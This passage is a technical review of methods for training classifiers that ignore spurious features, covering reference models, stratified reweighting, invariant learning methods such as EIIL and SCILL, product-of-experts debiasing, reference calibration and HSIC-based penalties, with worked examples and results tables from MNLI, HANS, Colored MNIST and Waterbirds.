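Two examples with the same score can still have very different spurious features. In the middle stratum, an image with colour 1 and patch 0 may get a partner with colour 0 and patch 1. Over 1,600 such pairs the differences roughly cancel, but over a handful they may not. Clivio, Falck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Score Matching for High-Dimensional Causal Inference*, found signs of this problem when they matched treated and untreated units in a dataset with 3,477 measurements per unit. Their measure of imbalance, the squared distance between the two groups' average measurements,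 was 5.1 on held-out data after matching on a score estimated by a neural network, compared with 3.4 without matching.

Their remedy is to match on the network's first layer, which had five units. The later layers compute the output from this layer, so if the output is the true score, the first layer is also a balancing score, and it retains more detail. Matching on it reduced the imbalance on held-out data to 3.9, which was still worse than no matching. On the data used to fit the network, the imbalance was 1.5, compared with 1.8 without matching. A builder could also match on an inner layer of r, but these results suggest checking the balance on held-out data.

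### References that pass the test and leave S predictive

A reference that outputs 0.5 for every image is independent of every label. The statistical-split algorithm would put all 10,000 images in one stratum, so every weight would be 1 and the data would not change. Label independence would hold, but each cue would still match the label 80% of the time.

A partly trained r is harder to notice. Suppose it has learned the colour but not the patch, and outputs 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the colour. This divides the images into two strata, and within each stratum the output is constant and therefore independent of the label. The table compares this r with a constant reference and an ideal one. Log loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability r assigns to the true label, so lower is better.

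| Reference | Strata | Accuracy of r | Log loss of r | Colour matches label after weighting | Patch matches label after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| colour only | 2 | 80% | 0.72 | 50% | 80% |
| colour and patch | 3 | 80% | 0.54 | 50% | 50% |

All three references pass the test for label independence, but only the last removes both cues. The last reference has the same accuracy as the colour-only reference, because also knowing the patch never changes which label is the better guess. The patch changes only how confident r should be, which affects the log loss.

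The output of the colour-only reference is coarser than P(Y | S), so by the converse of the balancing-score theorem it cannot be a balancing score. Clivio and colleagues bound the difference between the distributions of S under the two labels by the difference between the distributions of the score, plus two terms that measure how much S still depends on the label among examples with the same score. In the example, S differs between the labels by 0.6 in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. With an ideal r, the score also differs by 0.6 and the extra terms are zero, so balancing the score balances S. With a constant r, the score does not differ and the extra terms are 0.3 each. A test of label independence uses only the score, so it cannot detect these terms.

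Passing the test is therefore informative about S only if r predicts the label as well as S allows, as the ideal reference does in Chen and colleagues' guarantee. If annotators have recorded S, counting the labels for each value of S gives an estimate of the lowest loss that S allows. Without annotations, that lowest loss is unknown, and a falling loss could mean either that r is learning more of S or that it is starting to use the core features.

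An r that has memorised its training labels passes the test too. Its outputs are close to 0 or 1, so each stratum contains a single label, and a constant label is independent of everything. Reweighting also changes nothing, because P(Y = y | g) is 1 for every example and, with balanced labels, every example gets a weight of 0.5. To avoid this, Puli and colleagues use cross-fitting, in which the model that scores an example has trained only on other parts of the data. This keeps memorised labels out of the scores, but the scores can still depend on core features, because those predict the label on unseen examples too.

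## Can groups built from the reference make the target spurious-free?

Groups built from r are useful only if training on them discourages f from using S. Most group-based methods take their training step from invariant learning, a family of methods for data from several known environments. Invariant learning assumes that the relation between C and Y is the same in every environment and that the relation between S and Y varies. Restricting f to relations that hold in every environment should therefore make it stop using S. When the environments are unknown, groups built from r can take their place.

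### Learning what stays the same across groups

Invariant learning looks for features Φ(X), computed from the input, that satisfy

P(Y | Φ(X), g) = P(Y | Φ(X), g′) for all groups g and g′

If the two training sets of Colored MNIST are the groups, colour violates this constraint, because it agrees with the label 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other. Shape satisfies it, because it agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. A feature with the same value for every image would also satisfy it, so these methods minimise the loss as well.

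In practice, f trains with a penalty that approximates the constraint. Let R_g(f) be the average loss of f in group g. The usual version of IRM minimises

Σ_g [ R_g(f) + λ · (slope of R_g(w · f) at w = 1)² ]

where w multiplies the log-odds that f outputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope is not zero, f could lower its loss in that group by being more confident or less confident. V-REx, the usual version of risk extrapolation (REx), penalises differences in loss between the groups:

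Σ_g R_g(f) + λ · Var_g(R_g(f))

Suppose f uses only colour and assigns 85% probability to the label that colour indicates. That is too low for one training set and too high for the other, so the slopes are −0.087 and +0.087, and the losses are 0.34 and 0.51. A classifier that uses only shape, and assigns 75% probability to the label that shape indicates, has a slope of zero and a loss of 0.56 in both sets. Both penalties are therefore lower for shape. But colour has the lower average loss, so the IRM total is lower for shape only when λ is above about 19.

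How well this works depends on the groups. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, inserted shortcuts into three text datasets in three ways and made each shortcut stronger in one training environment than in the other. When the test data reversed the shortcut, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the result may not carry over to full networks. They also review an earlier study of MNLI in which IRM helped little when the environments were text genres, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

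### EIIL's two groups

EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, builds such groups from the pooled data:

1. Train r, usually by ERM, and keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to the first of two groups, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty of r as large as possible.
3. Assign the examples to groups at random according to these probabilities.
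4. Train f from scratch on the two groups with an invariant learner.

When S and Y each have two values and r uses S alone, their Proposition 1 confirms that the ideal split separates the examples where S agrees with Y (the majority) from the rest (the minority). In the proof, every majority example with S = 1 has label 1 and every minority example with S = 1 has label 0, so the probability of label 1 differs by 1 between the groups, the largest possible difference. The same holds for S = 0. Between the two original training sets of Colored MNIST, the difference is only 0.1.

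Splitting the images by label would also produce a difference of 1, but the groups would be useless, because every image in a group would have the same label. The IRM penalty happens to rule this split out. Colour agrees with the label for 85% of the images with each label, so rescaling a colour classifier's outputs would not lower its loss in either group, and the penalty for this split is zero. This steers EIIL towards the useful split, but it also shows that the penalty can be zero when f badly violates the constraint.

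On Colored MNIST, f reached 68.4% accuracy with the inferred groups and 65.5% with the original training sets, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise below 10%, shape became the better predictor, the ERM reference learned it, and EIIL failed. With a reference coded to use only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method given the true combinations of bird and background. EIIL put most of the rare combinations in the same group. The experiment trained f with Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimises the loss on the worst group, instead of with IRM, so it shows that the groups were informative but does not test whether the invariance constraint makes f spurious-free. EIIL also worked better with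 a reference that had not finished training, which Creager and colleagues attribute to ERM learning easy features such as background colour early.

### A weaker shortcut survives the split

Two groups may not be enough when there is more than one spurious cue. In a variant of the earlier example, 10,000 images have colour and a patch as spurious cues. Colour matches the label 90% of the time, the patch 70%, and shape, the core feature, 75%. The two labels are equally common, and the three features are independent of each other given the label.

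An ideal r predicts the label that colour indicates even when the patch indicates a different one, because colour is the stronger cue. The majority group therefore contains the images whose colour matches the label.

| Group | Images | Colour matches | Patch matches | Shape matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority | 9,000 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| minority | 1,000 | 0% | 70% | 75% |

The split makes colour unreliable, but the patch is equally predictive in both groups, so an invariant learner cannot distinguish it from a core feature. Chen and colleagues prove that the best classifier under the constraint here uses both the patch and the shape.

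They turn the problem into a general condition on groups, called falsity exposure. It requires that any spurious cue whose relation to the label is the same in every group be useless for predicting the label. Formally, if P(Y | h(S), g) is the same in every group g, then P(Y | h(S)) = P(Y), where h(S) is anything computed from the spurious features, such as the patch alone. Strata in which S and Y are independent satisfy this condition. No cue predicts the label inside such a stratum, so a cue's relation to the label can be the same in all strata only if the cue doesn't predict the label in the data as a whole.

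### Groups with different shares of each label

A reference that exposes every spurious cue is still not enough to make the target spurious-free. The ideal strata for these images are the four combinations of colour and patch, in which 95%, 79%, 21% and 5% of images have label 1. If a classifier uses only shape, the share of its label 1 predictions that are correct is 98%, 92%, 44% and 12.5% in the same strata. Because these shares differ, the shape classifier violates the invariance constraint, even though it is exactly the classifier that debiasing is meant to produce.

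The reason follows from Bayes' rule. If f is spurious-free, then for any output a,

odds of label 1 given f(X) = a and g = [P(f(X) = a | Y = 1) / P(f(X) = a | Y = 0)] × odds of label 1 in g

The fraction in brackets is the same in every group, because groups depend only on S and Y. If the odds of label 1 differ between groups, the left-hand side must differ too. A spurious-free f can therefore satisfy the constraint only if each label has the same share in every group. Chen and colleagues call this condition label balance.

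The majority and minority groups satisfy label balance in the colour-and-patch example and on Colored MNIST, but not on MNLI. EIIL's two groups on MNLI had 2.87 and 0.17 examples of one label for each example of another, so the odds differed by a factor of about 17. An invariance penalty on those groups would raise the loss of a classifier that ignored word overlap.

### SCILL and its theorem

Chen and colleagues designed SCILL (spurious-correlation-strata invariant learning with label-balancing) to satisfy both conditions. It divides the data into strata with the statistical-split algorithm, weights the examples by P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | g), and then trains f on the weighted strata with an invariance penalty such as IRM or V-REx.

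Their Theorem 5.1 states that the f that minimises this objective is spurious-free if four premises hold:

1. r uses S only.
2. r predicts the label as well as S allows, so its output is P(Y | S).
3. The output of r is independent of Y within every stratum.
4. The core and spurious features are independent given the label: C ⟂ S | Y.

The strata must also depend only on the output of r, and each must contain every label.

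These premises do more than the theorem claims. They make f spurious-free even without the invariance penalty.

**Derivation.** Take any stratum g.

- The stratum depends only on S, and C ⟂ S | Y, so P(c, s, y | g) = P(c | y) P(s, y | g).
- r is ideal and its output is independent of Y in the stratum, so S is independent of Y there too: P(s, y | g) = P(s | g) P(y | g).
- Multiplying by the weight P(y) / P(y | g) gives P(c | y) P(y) P(s | g) = P(c, y) P(s | g).

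In every weighted stratum, C and Y therefore have the same joint distribution as in the original data, and S is independent of both. Once C is known, S does not help to predict the label. The output with the lowest log loss is P(Y | C) in every stratum, so this is also the best output overall. It depends only on C, and C ⟂ S | Y, so f(X) ⟂ S | Y. ∎

Adding a V-REx or IRM penalty does not change this optimum. P(Y | C) has the same loss in every weighted stratum, so the V-REx penalty is zero, and no rescaling can reduce that loss, so the IRM penalty is also zero. A penalty can matter only when a premise fails or when training on a finite dataset does not find the optimum.

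Chen and colleagues' proof uses the penalty. It also assumes that if r gives two values of S the same output, those values are equally common. This does not follow, because two backgrounds can have the same share of waterbirds even if one appears twice as often. The derivation shows that the theorem needs neither the penalty nor this assumption.

Premises 1 and 2 describe an ideal reference, which is hard to build and hard to verify without annotations. Premise 4 describes the data, so no choice of r can make it true. It holds by construction in the colour-and-patch images but is doubtful for word overlap in MNLI.

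### The test with two shortcuts

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Patched-Colored MNIST, the digit images they also used when varying the split threshold. The dataset has the same proportions as the colour-and-patch example. In the test set, colour and patch are both random, so a classifier that uses only these cues should score 50%. One that uses only shape should score 75%, the best attainable without colour or patch. The reference was again an ERM network, which may also have responded to shape.

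The table also gives each network's accuracy on validation images with the training proportions, because the two accuracies together suggest which feature the network used. Every method except ERM used the IRM penalty. Chen and colleagues chose the penalty's settings by validating on the inferred groups, and chose ERM's settings using ordinary validation data.

| Classifier | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
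|---|---|---|
| *colour only (expected)* | 90% | 50% |
| *patch only (expected)* | 70% | 50% |
| *shape only (expected)* | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 90.2% | 50.6% |
| EIIL | 69.8% | 51.0% |
| IRM on the true majority/minority split | 90.2% | 50.7% |
| SCILL | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| SCILL with the true spurious reference | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| SCILL without weights | 90.3% | 50.9% |

ERM's accuracies match those of a colour classifier. EIIL's match those of a patch classifier, as expected if its split exposed colour but not the patch. SCILL's are much closer to those of the shape classifier, and closer still when its reference uses only the true spurious cues.

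EIIL's test accuracy of 51% is lower than the theory predicts. The best classifier under the constraint combines shape and patch. When they disagree, it gives the label indicated by shape a probability of 56%, so its guess always follows shape and its test accuracy would be 75%. It would still not be spurious-free, because its probabilities would depend on the patch, but test accuracy would not show this. The 51% must therefore also be due to how the network was trained or how its settings were chosen. The network trained on the true majority/minority split is further evidence of this, because its accuracies match those of a colour classifier even though its groups fully exposed colour.

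Removing the weights from SCILL brought accuracy down to ERM's level. Smaller errors in the weights also reduced accuracy. With the true spurious reference, understating one label's share of each group by a factor of 1.2 reduced test accuracy from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a factor of 2 reduced it to 56.2%. These results are evidence that label balance matters. But the paper's ablations always keep the penalty, so they do not show whether the penalty improves on using the weights alone.

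The PGI penalty is an exception. It compares the average output for each label across groups, which approximates independence between f(X) and the group given Y, so the argument for label balance doesn't apply to it. When Chen and colleagues chose the settings on data like the test set, SCILL with PGI reached 66.8% without weights and 67.3% with them. But cMMD, which compares the whole distribution of outputs for each label, reached only 54.5% without weights, so conditioning on the label alone doesn't explain PGI's success.

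### Choosing the model and the threshold

Each method has settings, such as λ and the number of training steps, that must be chosen without knowing the test results. Ordinary validation data have the same shortcuts as the training data, so choosing settings on them favours models that use the shortcuts. Chen and colleagues therefore also used the inferred groups for validation. They assigned each validation example to the stratum with the nearest average output of r, gave it the weight used in training, and kept the settings that did best on the weighted data. They also tried choosing the settings on data like the test set, which gives an optimistic estimate because a real user would not have such data. The table shows test accuracy on Patched-Colored MNIST with the IRM penalty.

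| Data used to choose the settings | EIIL | SCILL |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary validation data | 50.6% | 62.5% |
| inferred groups | 51.0% | 67.5% |
| data like the test set | 63.6% | 67.5% |

SCILL beats EIIL by 16.5 points when the inferred groups are used to select the model, but by only 3.9 points when test-like data are used. EIIL had produced a network with 63.6% accuracy, but neither of the more realistic selection rules picked it. Much of SCILL's benefit may therefore come from making good models easier to recognise. The weighted strata help with this because a model that relies on colour does badly on them.

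Creager and colleagues also call the choice of settings an open problem. They describe their own results as an optimistic view of invariant learning because they reused settings that earlier researchers had found with limited validation data. They cite a large comparison on image tasks in which neither IRM nor other invariant learners consistently beat ERM when settings were chosen carefully and fairly.

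The threshold of the statistical-split algorithm matters less over most of the tested range. With the inferred groups used for validation, SCILL scored 67.8% at a t-statistic threshold of 20, 67.9% at 15 and 67.5% at 10. At 5, accuracy fell to 61.9% and varied much more between runs. The number of strata does not explain this drop, because SCILL still scored 67.5% with the rule based on a p-value of 0.01, which produced even more strata.

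### Results on language

For MNLI, Chen and colleagues used a reference trained on hand-made word-overlap features and tested a BERT target on HANS. They copied the scores of the last two methods in the table from an earlier paper that used the same reference. Product of experts combines the outputs of r and f during training, and confidence regularization makes f less confident on examples that r gets right.

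| Method | Settings chosen on | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ordinary validation data | 84.1% | 64.9 ± 3.0% |
| EIIL, IRM | inferred groups | 84.0% | 65.4 ± 0.9% |
| EIIL with balanced labels, IRM | inferred groups | 83.2% | 61.3 ± 0.3% |
| SCILL, IRM | inferred groups | 82.7% | 69.8 ± 1.3% |
| SCILL without weights, IRM | inferred groups | 83.8% | 65.6 ± 1.5% |
| product of experts | ordinary validation data | 82.8% | 69.2 ± 2.6% |
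| confidence regularization | ordinary validation data | 84.3% | 69.1 ± 1.2% |

SCILL gained about five points over ERM on HANS and lost a little over one point on MNLI. Both parts of the method seem necessary, since neither balancing the labels in EIIL's two groups nor stratifying without weights helped.

SCILL compares less favourably with methods that don't use groups. When its model selection also used ordinary validation data, SCILL scored 69.1% on HANS with IRM and 69.7% with V-REx. Product of experts scored 69.2%, and these differences are all smaller than the variation between runs. Confidence regularization did as well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. The theorem justifies SCILL more clearly than its HANS score does, but the theorem's premises are least secure on MNLI. All the SCILL results come from the paper that proposed it.

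### Later methods still use two groups

Several later methods still divide examples into a majority and a minority. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) divides each class by whether an example's features lie closest to the centre of its own class. If the spurious feature is too weak, some classes have no minority, and the method cannot make the estimate it needs for those classes.

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use EIIL's groups to select a model rather than to train one. They retrain the last layer of an ERM network on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples. To set that number, they divide the validation data with EIIL, divide each group again by label, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group. Within a class, the share of rare examples differed between the two EIIL groups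 by 28.7 percentage points on average, while a perfect split would give a difference of 100 points.

This rule can miss a weaker shortcut for the same reason that training on the groups can. If the patch in the colour-and-patch example matched the label 80% of the time, a patch classifier would be 80% accurate in both groups, compared with 75% for the shape classifier. However, Ghaznavi and colleagues tested their method on a dataset with two independent shortcuts, only one of them annotated, and found it more robust to the two together than methods that used the annotations, which protect only against the annotated shortcut.

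*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the data using the model being trained instead of a separate reference. After some ordinary training, it measures how much closer each example's features are to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class. It then splits the examples at the median and continues training with the IRM and V-REx penalties together. A median split limits the contrast between the groups when exceptions to the shortcut are rare. In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong background. Even if all 240 fall in the lower half, the background still agrees with the bird in 90% of that half, compared with 100% of the upper half.

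Invariant learning is harder when the environments differ little. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, under their assumptions, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments differ, so halving γ quadruples the data required. They also prove, under an assumption about computational hardness, that for some datasets exhaustive search can identify the invariant features but no efficient algorithm can reliably find them.

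In ProME's ablation, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 78.9%. With groups from a separate, fixed reference model, worst-group accuracy was 69.0%. But ProME then refits the last layer on validation data annotated with the spurious feature. After this step, worst-group accuracy was 90.3% with ProME's own groups and 90.6% with the fixed reference model's groups.

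## What happens when the reference is divided out or kept at a distance?

Stratifying and weighting change the data on which f trains. Other methods use the reference r directly in training f and leave the data unchanged. One multiplies the outputs of r and f during training, so that training does not push f to learn what r already provides. Another penalizes statistical dependence between the outputs of f and r.

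### The product of experts

In a product of experts, the builder first trains r and then keeps it fixed. For each example, training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

p̂(y) ∝ f_y(x) · r_y(x)

The loss compares p̂ with the true label, but only f changes in response. After training, f makes predictions alone. Log loss is lowest when p̂ equals P(Y | X), so with enough data and a flexible enough network the best f is

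f ∝ P(Y | X) / r

The justification that Clark and colleagues give for this division relies on C ⟂ S | Y, the same assumption about the data that SCILL needs. If X consists of C and S, the derivation has three steps:

1. P(y | c, s) ∝ P(y | c) · P(s | y, c), by Bayes' rule.
2. P(s | y, c) = P(s | y), because C ⟂ S | Y.
3. P(s | y) ∝ P(y | s) / P(y), by Bayes' rule again.

Together they give P(y | c, s) ∝ P(y | c) · P(y | s) / P(y). If r is ideal and outputs P(Y | S), dividing by it leaves f ∝ P(Y | C) / P(Y). With balanced labels this is P(Y | C), which is also the optimum on SCILL's weighted strata. With unbalanced labels f still depends only on C, but it favours rarer labels more than P(Y | C) does.

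*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that weighting each example by 1 divided by r's probability for its true label has the same optimum as the product, but the two methods train differently. With two classes, the gradient of the product's loss with respect to f's log-odds is at most 1 for any example. Weighting multiplies each example's gradient by its weight, which would be 58 for each waterbird on land in the set of 4,000 pictures. But with the product, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge, examples that r already classifies well contribute little to the loss, so f effectively trains on less data.

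### What an overconfident reference does

Suppose the two labels are equally common, C indicates the right label 75% of the time (odds of 3), and S does so 90% of the time (odds of 9). When C and S agree, the combined odds are 3 × 9 = 27, a probability of 96%. When they conflict, the odds for the label that C indicates are 3/9 = 1/3, a probability of 25%, so an ordinary classifier follows S. Dividing by the odds from an ideal r gives 27/9 = 3 when they agree and (1/3)/(1/9) = 3 when they conflict. In both cases, f assigns a probability of 75% to the label that C indicates.

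If r is overconfident and gives 99% to the label that S indicates, its odds for that label are 99. The odds for the label that C indicates then become 27/99 (a probability of 21%) when C and S agree, and (1/3)/(1/99) = 33 (97%) when they conflict. f uses S in reverse, because in both cases it picks the label that S does not indicate.

| r's probability for S's label | f's probability for C's label, S agrees | f's probability for C's label, S conflicts | f's guess |
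|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 44% | same as S |
| 90% | 75% | 75% | same as C |
| 95% | 59% | 86% | same as C |
| 99% | 21% | 97% | opposite of S |

If S were random in the test data, f would be right 50% of the time in the top and bottom rows and 75% in the middle two. f is spurious-free only when r is exactly 90%, but any r between 75% and 96% leads to the right guesses, so an accuracy test would not distinguish 90% from the other values in that range.

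Xiong and colleagues prove a more general version for two classes. The calibration error of r is the gap between the probability it outputs and the frequency of the label among examples with that output. Once this error passes a threshold, f matches the predictions of P(Y | C) less often as the error grows. The threshold is lower when C is a weaker predictor. If C were right only 60% of the time in the example, r would have to lie between 86% and 93%.

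A second theorem concerns accuracy on data like the training set. f predicts a different label from the best ordinary classifier exactly when r gives that classifier's label a higher probability than P(Y | X) does. When C and S conflict, the best ordinary classifier gives S's label 75% and an ideal r gives it 90%, so f predicts a different label, as debiasing intends. When C and S agree, f predicts a different label only if r gives their shared label more than 96%, and this lowers accuracy with no debiasing benefit.

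Strata are immune to this kind of error, because an overconfident r still produces the same groups and the weights come from counting labels.

### Calibrating the reference first

Xiong and colleagues therefore recalibrated r before training f. They tried temperature scaling, which divides r's raw scores by one fitted constant, and Dirichlet calibration, which fits a linear transformation of r's log-probabilities. For MNLI, they used a word-overlap reference and tested f on HANS. For FEVER, a dataset in which a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, they used a reference that received only the claim and tested f on the challenge set FEVER-Symmetric. The table shows their results for the product of experts.

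| Calibration of r | Error of r, word overlap | MNLI | HANS | Error of r, claim only | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *no reference used* | – | 84.2% | 61.2 ± 3.2% | – | 56.5 ± 0.9% |
| none | 9.83 | 82.8% | 68.1 ± 3.4% | 7.11 | 62.0 ± 1.3% |
| temperature scaling | 7.70 | 83.9% | 69.1 ± 2.8% | 6.23 | 63.3 ± 0.9% |
| Dirichlet | 4.47 | 84.1% | 70.7 ± 1.5% | 1.73 | 65.9 ± 1.1% |

Better calibration was associated with better results on both tasks, and on MNLI it recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to debiasing. But Dirichlet calibration can also change which label r ranks highest. It raised the accuracy of the word-overlap reference from 54.8% to 69.9%, so some of the gain on HANS may come from a more accurate reference. Temperature scaling doesn't change r's predicted labels, so it is a better test of calibration alone. Its gain on HANS was one point, well within the variation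 between runs.

Calibration did not help everywhere. With a hypothesis-only reference, accuracy on a hard subset of MNLI stayed between 79.4% and 79.6%. That reference had been underconfident, and calibrating it slightly lowered ordinary MNLI accuracy, as the second theorem would suggest. On photographs, with a small-patch network as r, the differences were negligible. Xiong and colleagues suggest this is because image classes are less open to dispute than entailment, which makes C a stronger predictor. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since if C were right 99% of the time in the example above, any r between about 8% and 99.9% would lead to the right guesses.

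### When the shortcut is only sometimes reliable

Perfect calibration is not enough if C ⟂ S | Y fails. Clark and colleagues constructed such a failure by adding two artificial tokens to each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of the examples, the first token indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and in the other 20% it was random. The second token showed which of these two groups the example belonged to, but r received only the first token.

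Averaged over both kinds, the first token indicates the right label about 79% of the time. An ideal r outputs 79% in every case, which is too low for the reliable examples and too high for the random ones. By the division formula, an f with no other evidence would give the indicated label 55% on the reliable examples and 6% on the random ones. An unbiased model would give it 33%. The trained network also had the sentences as evidence, and it gave the indicated label an average of 22.5% on the random examples. It had learned to cancel r's contribution wherever the last token showed that r was unreliable.

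Their remedy, Learned-Mixin, lets the network adjust r's influence on each example:

p̂(y) ∝ f_y(x) · r_y(x)^g(x)

where g(x) is a learned number that cannot be negative. On the artificial test this brought the average back to 34.5% and raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on random tokens. It also helped on a visual question-answering dataset in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. There the plain product scored 39.9%, hardly better than the 39.2% of ordinary training, and Learned-Mixin scored 48.7%.

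But the learned exponent removes the guarantee, because f can learn the shortcut and set g to 0, which turns the method back into ordinary training. Something close to this happened on the question-answering test with added sentences, where g averaged 0.13 with the tailored reference and the F1 score was 42.3, just below the 42.5 of ordinary training. An extra penalty that forces r to contribute raised the average g to 5.16 and F1 to 51.8. However, that F1 score is optimistic because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, as they acknowledge. Calibrating the reference didn't help Learned-Mixin either in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, where its accuracy on HANS fell from 65.5% to 62.7% with the Dirichlet-calibrated reference.

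### Weights that do not balance the labels

Dividing and weighting share an optimum only if the weights are right. Clark and colleagues compared their product with a baseline that weights each example by 1 minus the probability r gives its true label. In one test, an added token named the correct label only 3% of the time, so it effectively ruled one label out. The baseline scored 70.4%, the product 77.3% and ordinary training 68.1%. They attributed the baseline's result to a general weakness of weighting, since r gives nearly every true label a probability of about 50%, which makes the weights almost uniform. But weighting by 1 divided by r's probability would give the examples where the token is correct a weight of about 33 and the rest about 2, which balances the three labels exactly. That balance would depend on only 3% of the examples, so weighting would still have a weakness here, but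 the baseline's formula made it worse.

The preprint *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) has a more basic problem, which is that its example weights don't depend on the label. Mathew trained a small language model on SNLI with a hypothesis-only reference. Despite the title, the method doesn't multiply the models' outputs. It weights each example by 1 / confidence^1.5, where confidence is the highest probability that r gives to any label, right or wrong. Two examples with the same hypothesis therefore get the same weight even if r is right about one and wrong about the other. These weights leave P(Y | X) unchanged, so the best possible f is the same as in ordinary training. Any benefit has to come from the limits of the network or its training.

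Mathew reports that accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while the model's agreement with r fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Lower agreement isn't always better, because a perfect classifier would agree with r as often as r is right. The preprint gives the accuracy of r, the hypothesis-only model, as 57.7% in some places and 45.80% in another. If 57.7% is correct, the model's agreement with r moved further from a perfect classifier's. On 150 test pairs with negation and many shared words, accuracy was 82.7% compared with 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs. The figure comparing exponents shows simulated results, so it isn't evidence for choosing 1.5.

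### A length-only reference for a reward model

The product could also be used with reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers with people's preferences marked, and the difference between its two scores gives the log-odds that the first answer is preferred. If people tend to prefer longer answers regardless of content, length is a spurious feature. A length-only reference r would receive only the two word counts. Because multiplying odds means adding log-odds, training would add r's log-odds to the difference in scores, and the finished reward model would be used without r.

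Calibration would matter here too. Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), but r outputs 80% (odds of 4). The reward model's odds for the longer answer are then 1.5/4, so it gives the shorter one a 73% chance of winning. Training a model on those scores would favor shorter answers. C ⟂ S | Y is also doubtful for length, because including a necessary step makes an answer longer, and dividing out length would remove part of the credit for that step.

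### Penalizing dependence between the models

ReBias, the method of Bahng and colleagues, measures the dependence between f and a restricted reference with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For a batch of m examples, a standard estimate is

HSIC(f, r) = trace(K H L H) / (m − 1)²

K is a table of the similarity between f's outputs for each pair of examples, with K_ij = exp(−‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖² / 2σ²), and L is the same table for r. The matrix H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when pairs of examples with similar outputs under r also have similar outputs under f. With this kind of similarity function, its exact value is zero only if the outputs are independent. An f whose output was always the opposite of a two-class r's would have the same HSIC as one whose output was always the same, so the penalty also discourages using S in reverse.

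Bahng and colleagues use an unbiased variant of the estimate and apply it to the features that each network passes to its last layer. The training loop, as Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reconstruct it from the released code, repeats two updates for each batch:

1. Change f to lower L(f) + λ · HSIC(f, r).
2. Change r to lower L(r) − λ_r · HSIC(f, r).

Here L is the ordinary loss, and the original experiments set both λ and λ_r to 1. The second update makes r follow f as closely as its restricted architecture allows, so f must become independent of a reference that keeps changing, not a fixed one. Bahng and colleagues prove that, for linear functions of normally distributed inputs, independence means orthogonal weight vectors, after allowing for correlations in the input, but they have no equivalent result for neural networks.

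Their main test used digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each of the ten digits. The table shows accuracy on randomly coloured digits in the original experiments and in the replication by Chakraborty and Das.

| Colour matches digit in training | Ordinary, original | ReBias, original | Ordinary, replication | ReBias, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
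| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 98.0% | – | – | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| 90.0% | – | – | 98.1% | 97.9% |

Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1% of the original. But at a correlation of 99.7%, ordinary training did 15 points better in their runs than in the original, so the gain from ReBias was 13 points instead of 31. They also tested weaker correlations and found no benefit at 99% or below, so ReBias helps on this dataset only when almost every image follows the pattern.

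On photographs, the original experiments found a smaller gain in accuracy, from 88.8% to 90.5% when averaged over combinations of texture and class. On the mime artist's clips, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.4%. The replication failed on photographs because the gradients exploded after the first pass through the data. Limited memory had restricted it to batches of 16 images instead of 128, and the original team confirmed that HSIC needs large batches. The failure therefore shows that the method needs a lot of memory, but not whether the original result holds. Chakraborty and Das also report that the code released with ReBias does not implement Learned-Mixin as an ensemble, so that method's very low scores in the original comparison are hard to interpret.

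### Plain or conditional independence

ReBias penalizes plain dependence between f and r. In Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Coditional Adversarial Debiasing*, the central theorem is that this is the wrong target when S correlates with Y. Their proof covers the linear case. Suppose Y = ζC and S = αC + noise, where α is the strength of the spurious link. A perfect classifier outputs ζC, so

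Cov(f(X), S) = ζ · α · Var(C)

The covariance is zero only if C never varies, the label does not depend on C, or the data are unbiased (α = 0). When the label is held fixed, the covariance is zero.

For a perfect classifier, the result holds even without linearity. Its output is Y, so it depends on S whenever Y does, as in the bird pictures, but it is constant once the label is given. A plain penalty therefore pulls f away from the correct answers, while one conditioned on the label does not. This might explain why ReBias did no better than ordinary training at the weaker correlations, though most of those differences are too small to be conclusive.

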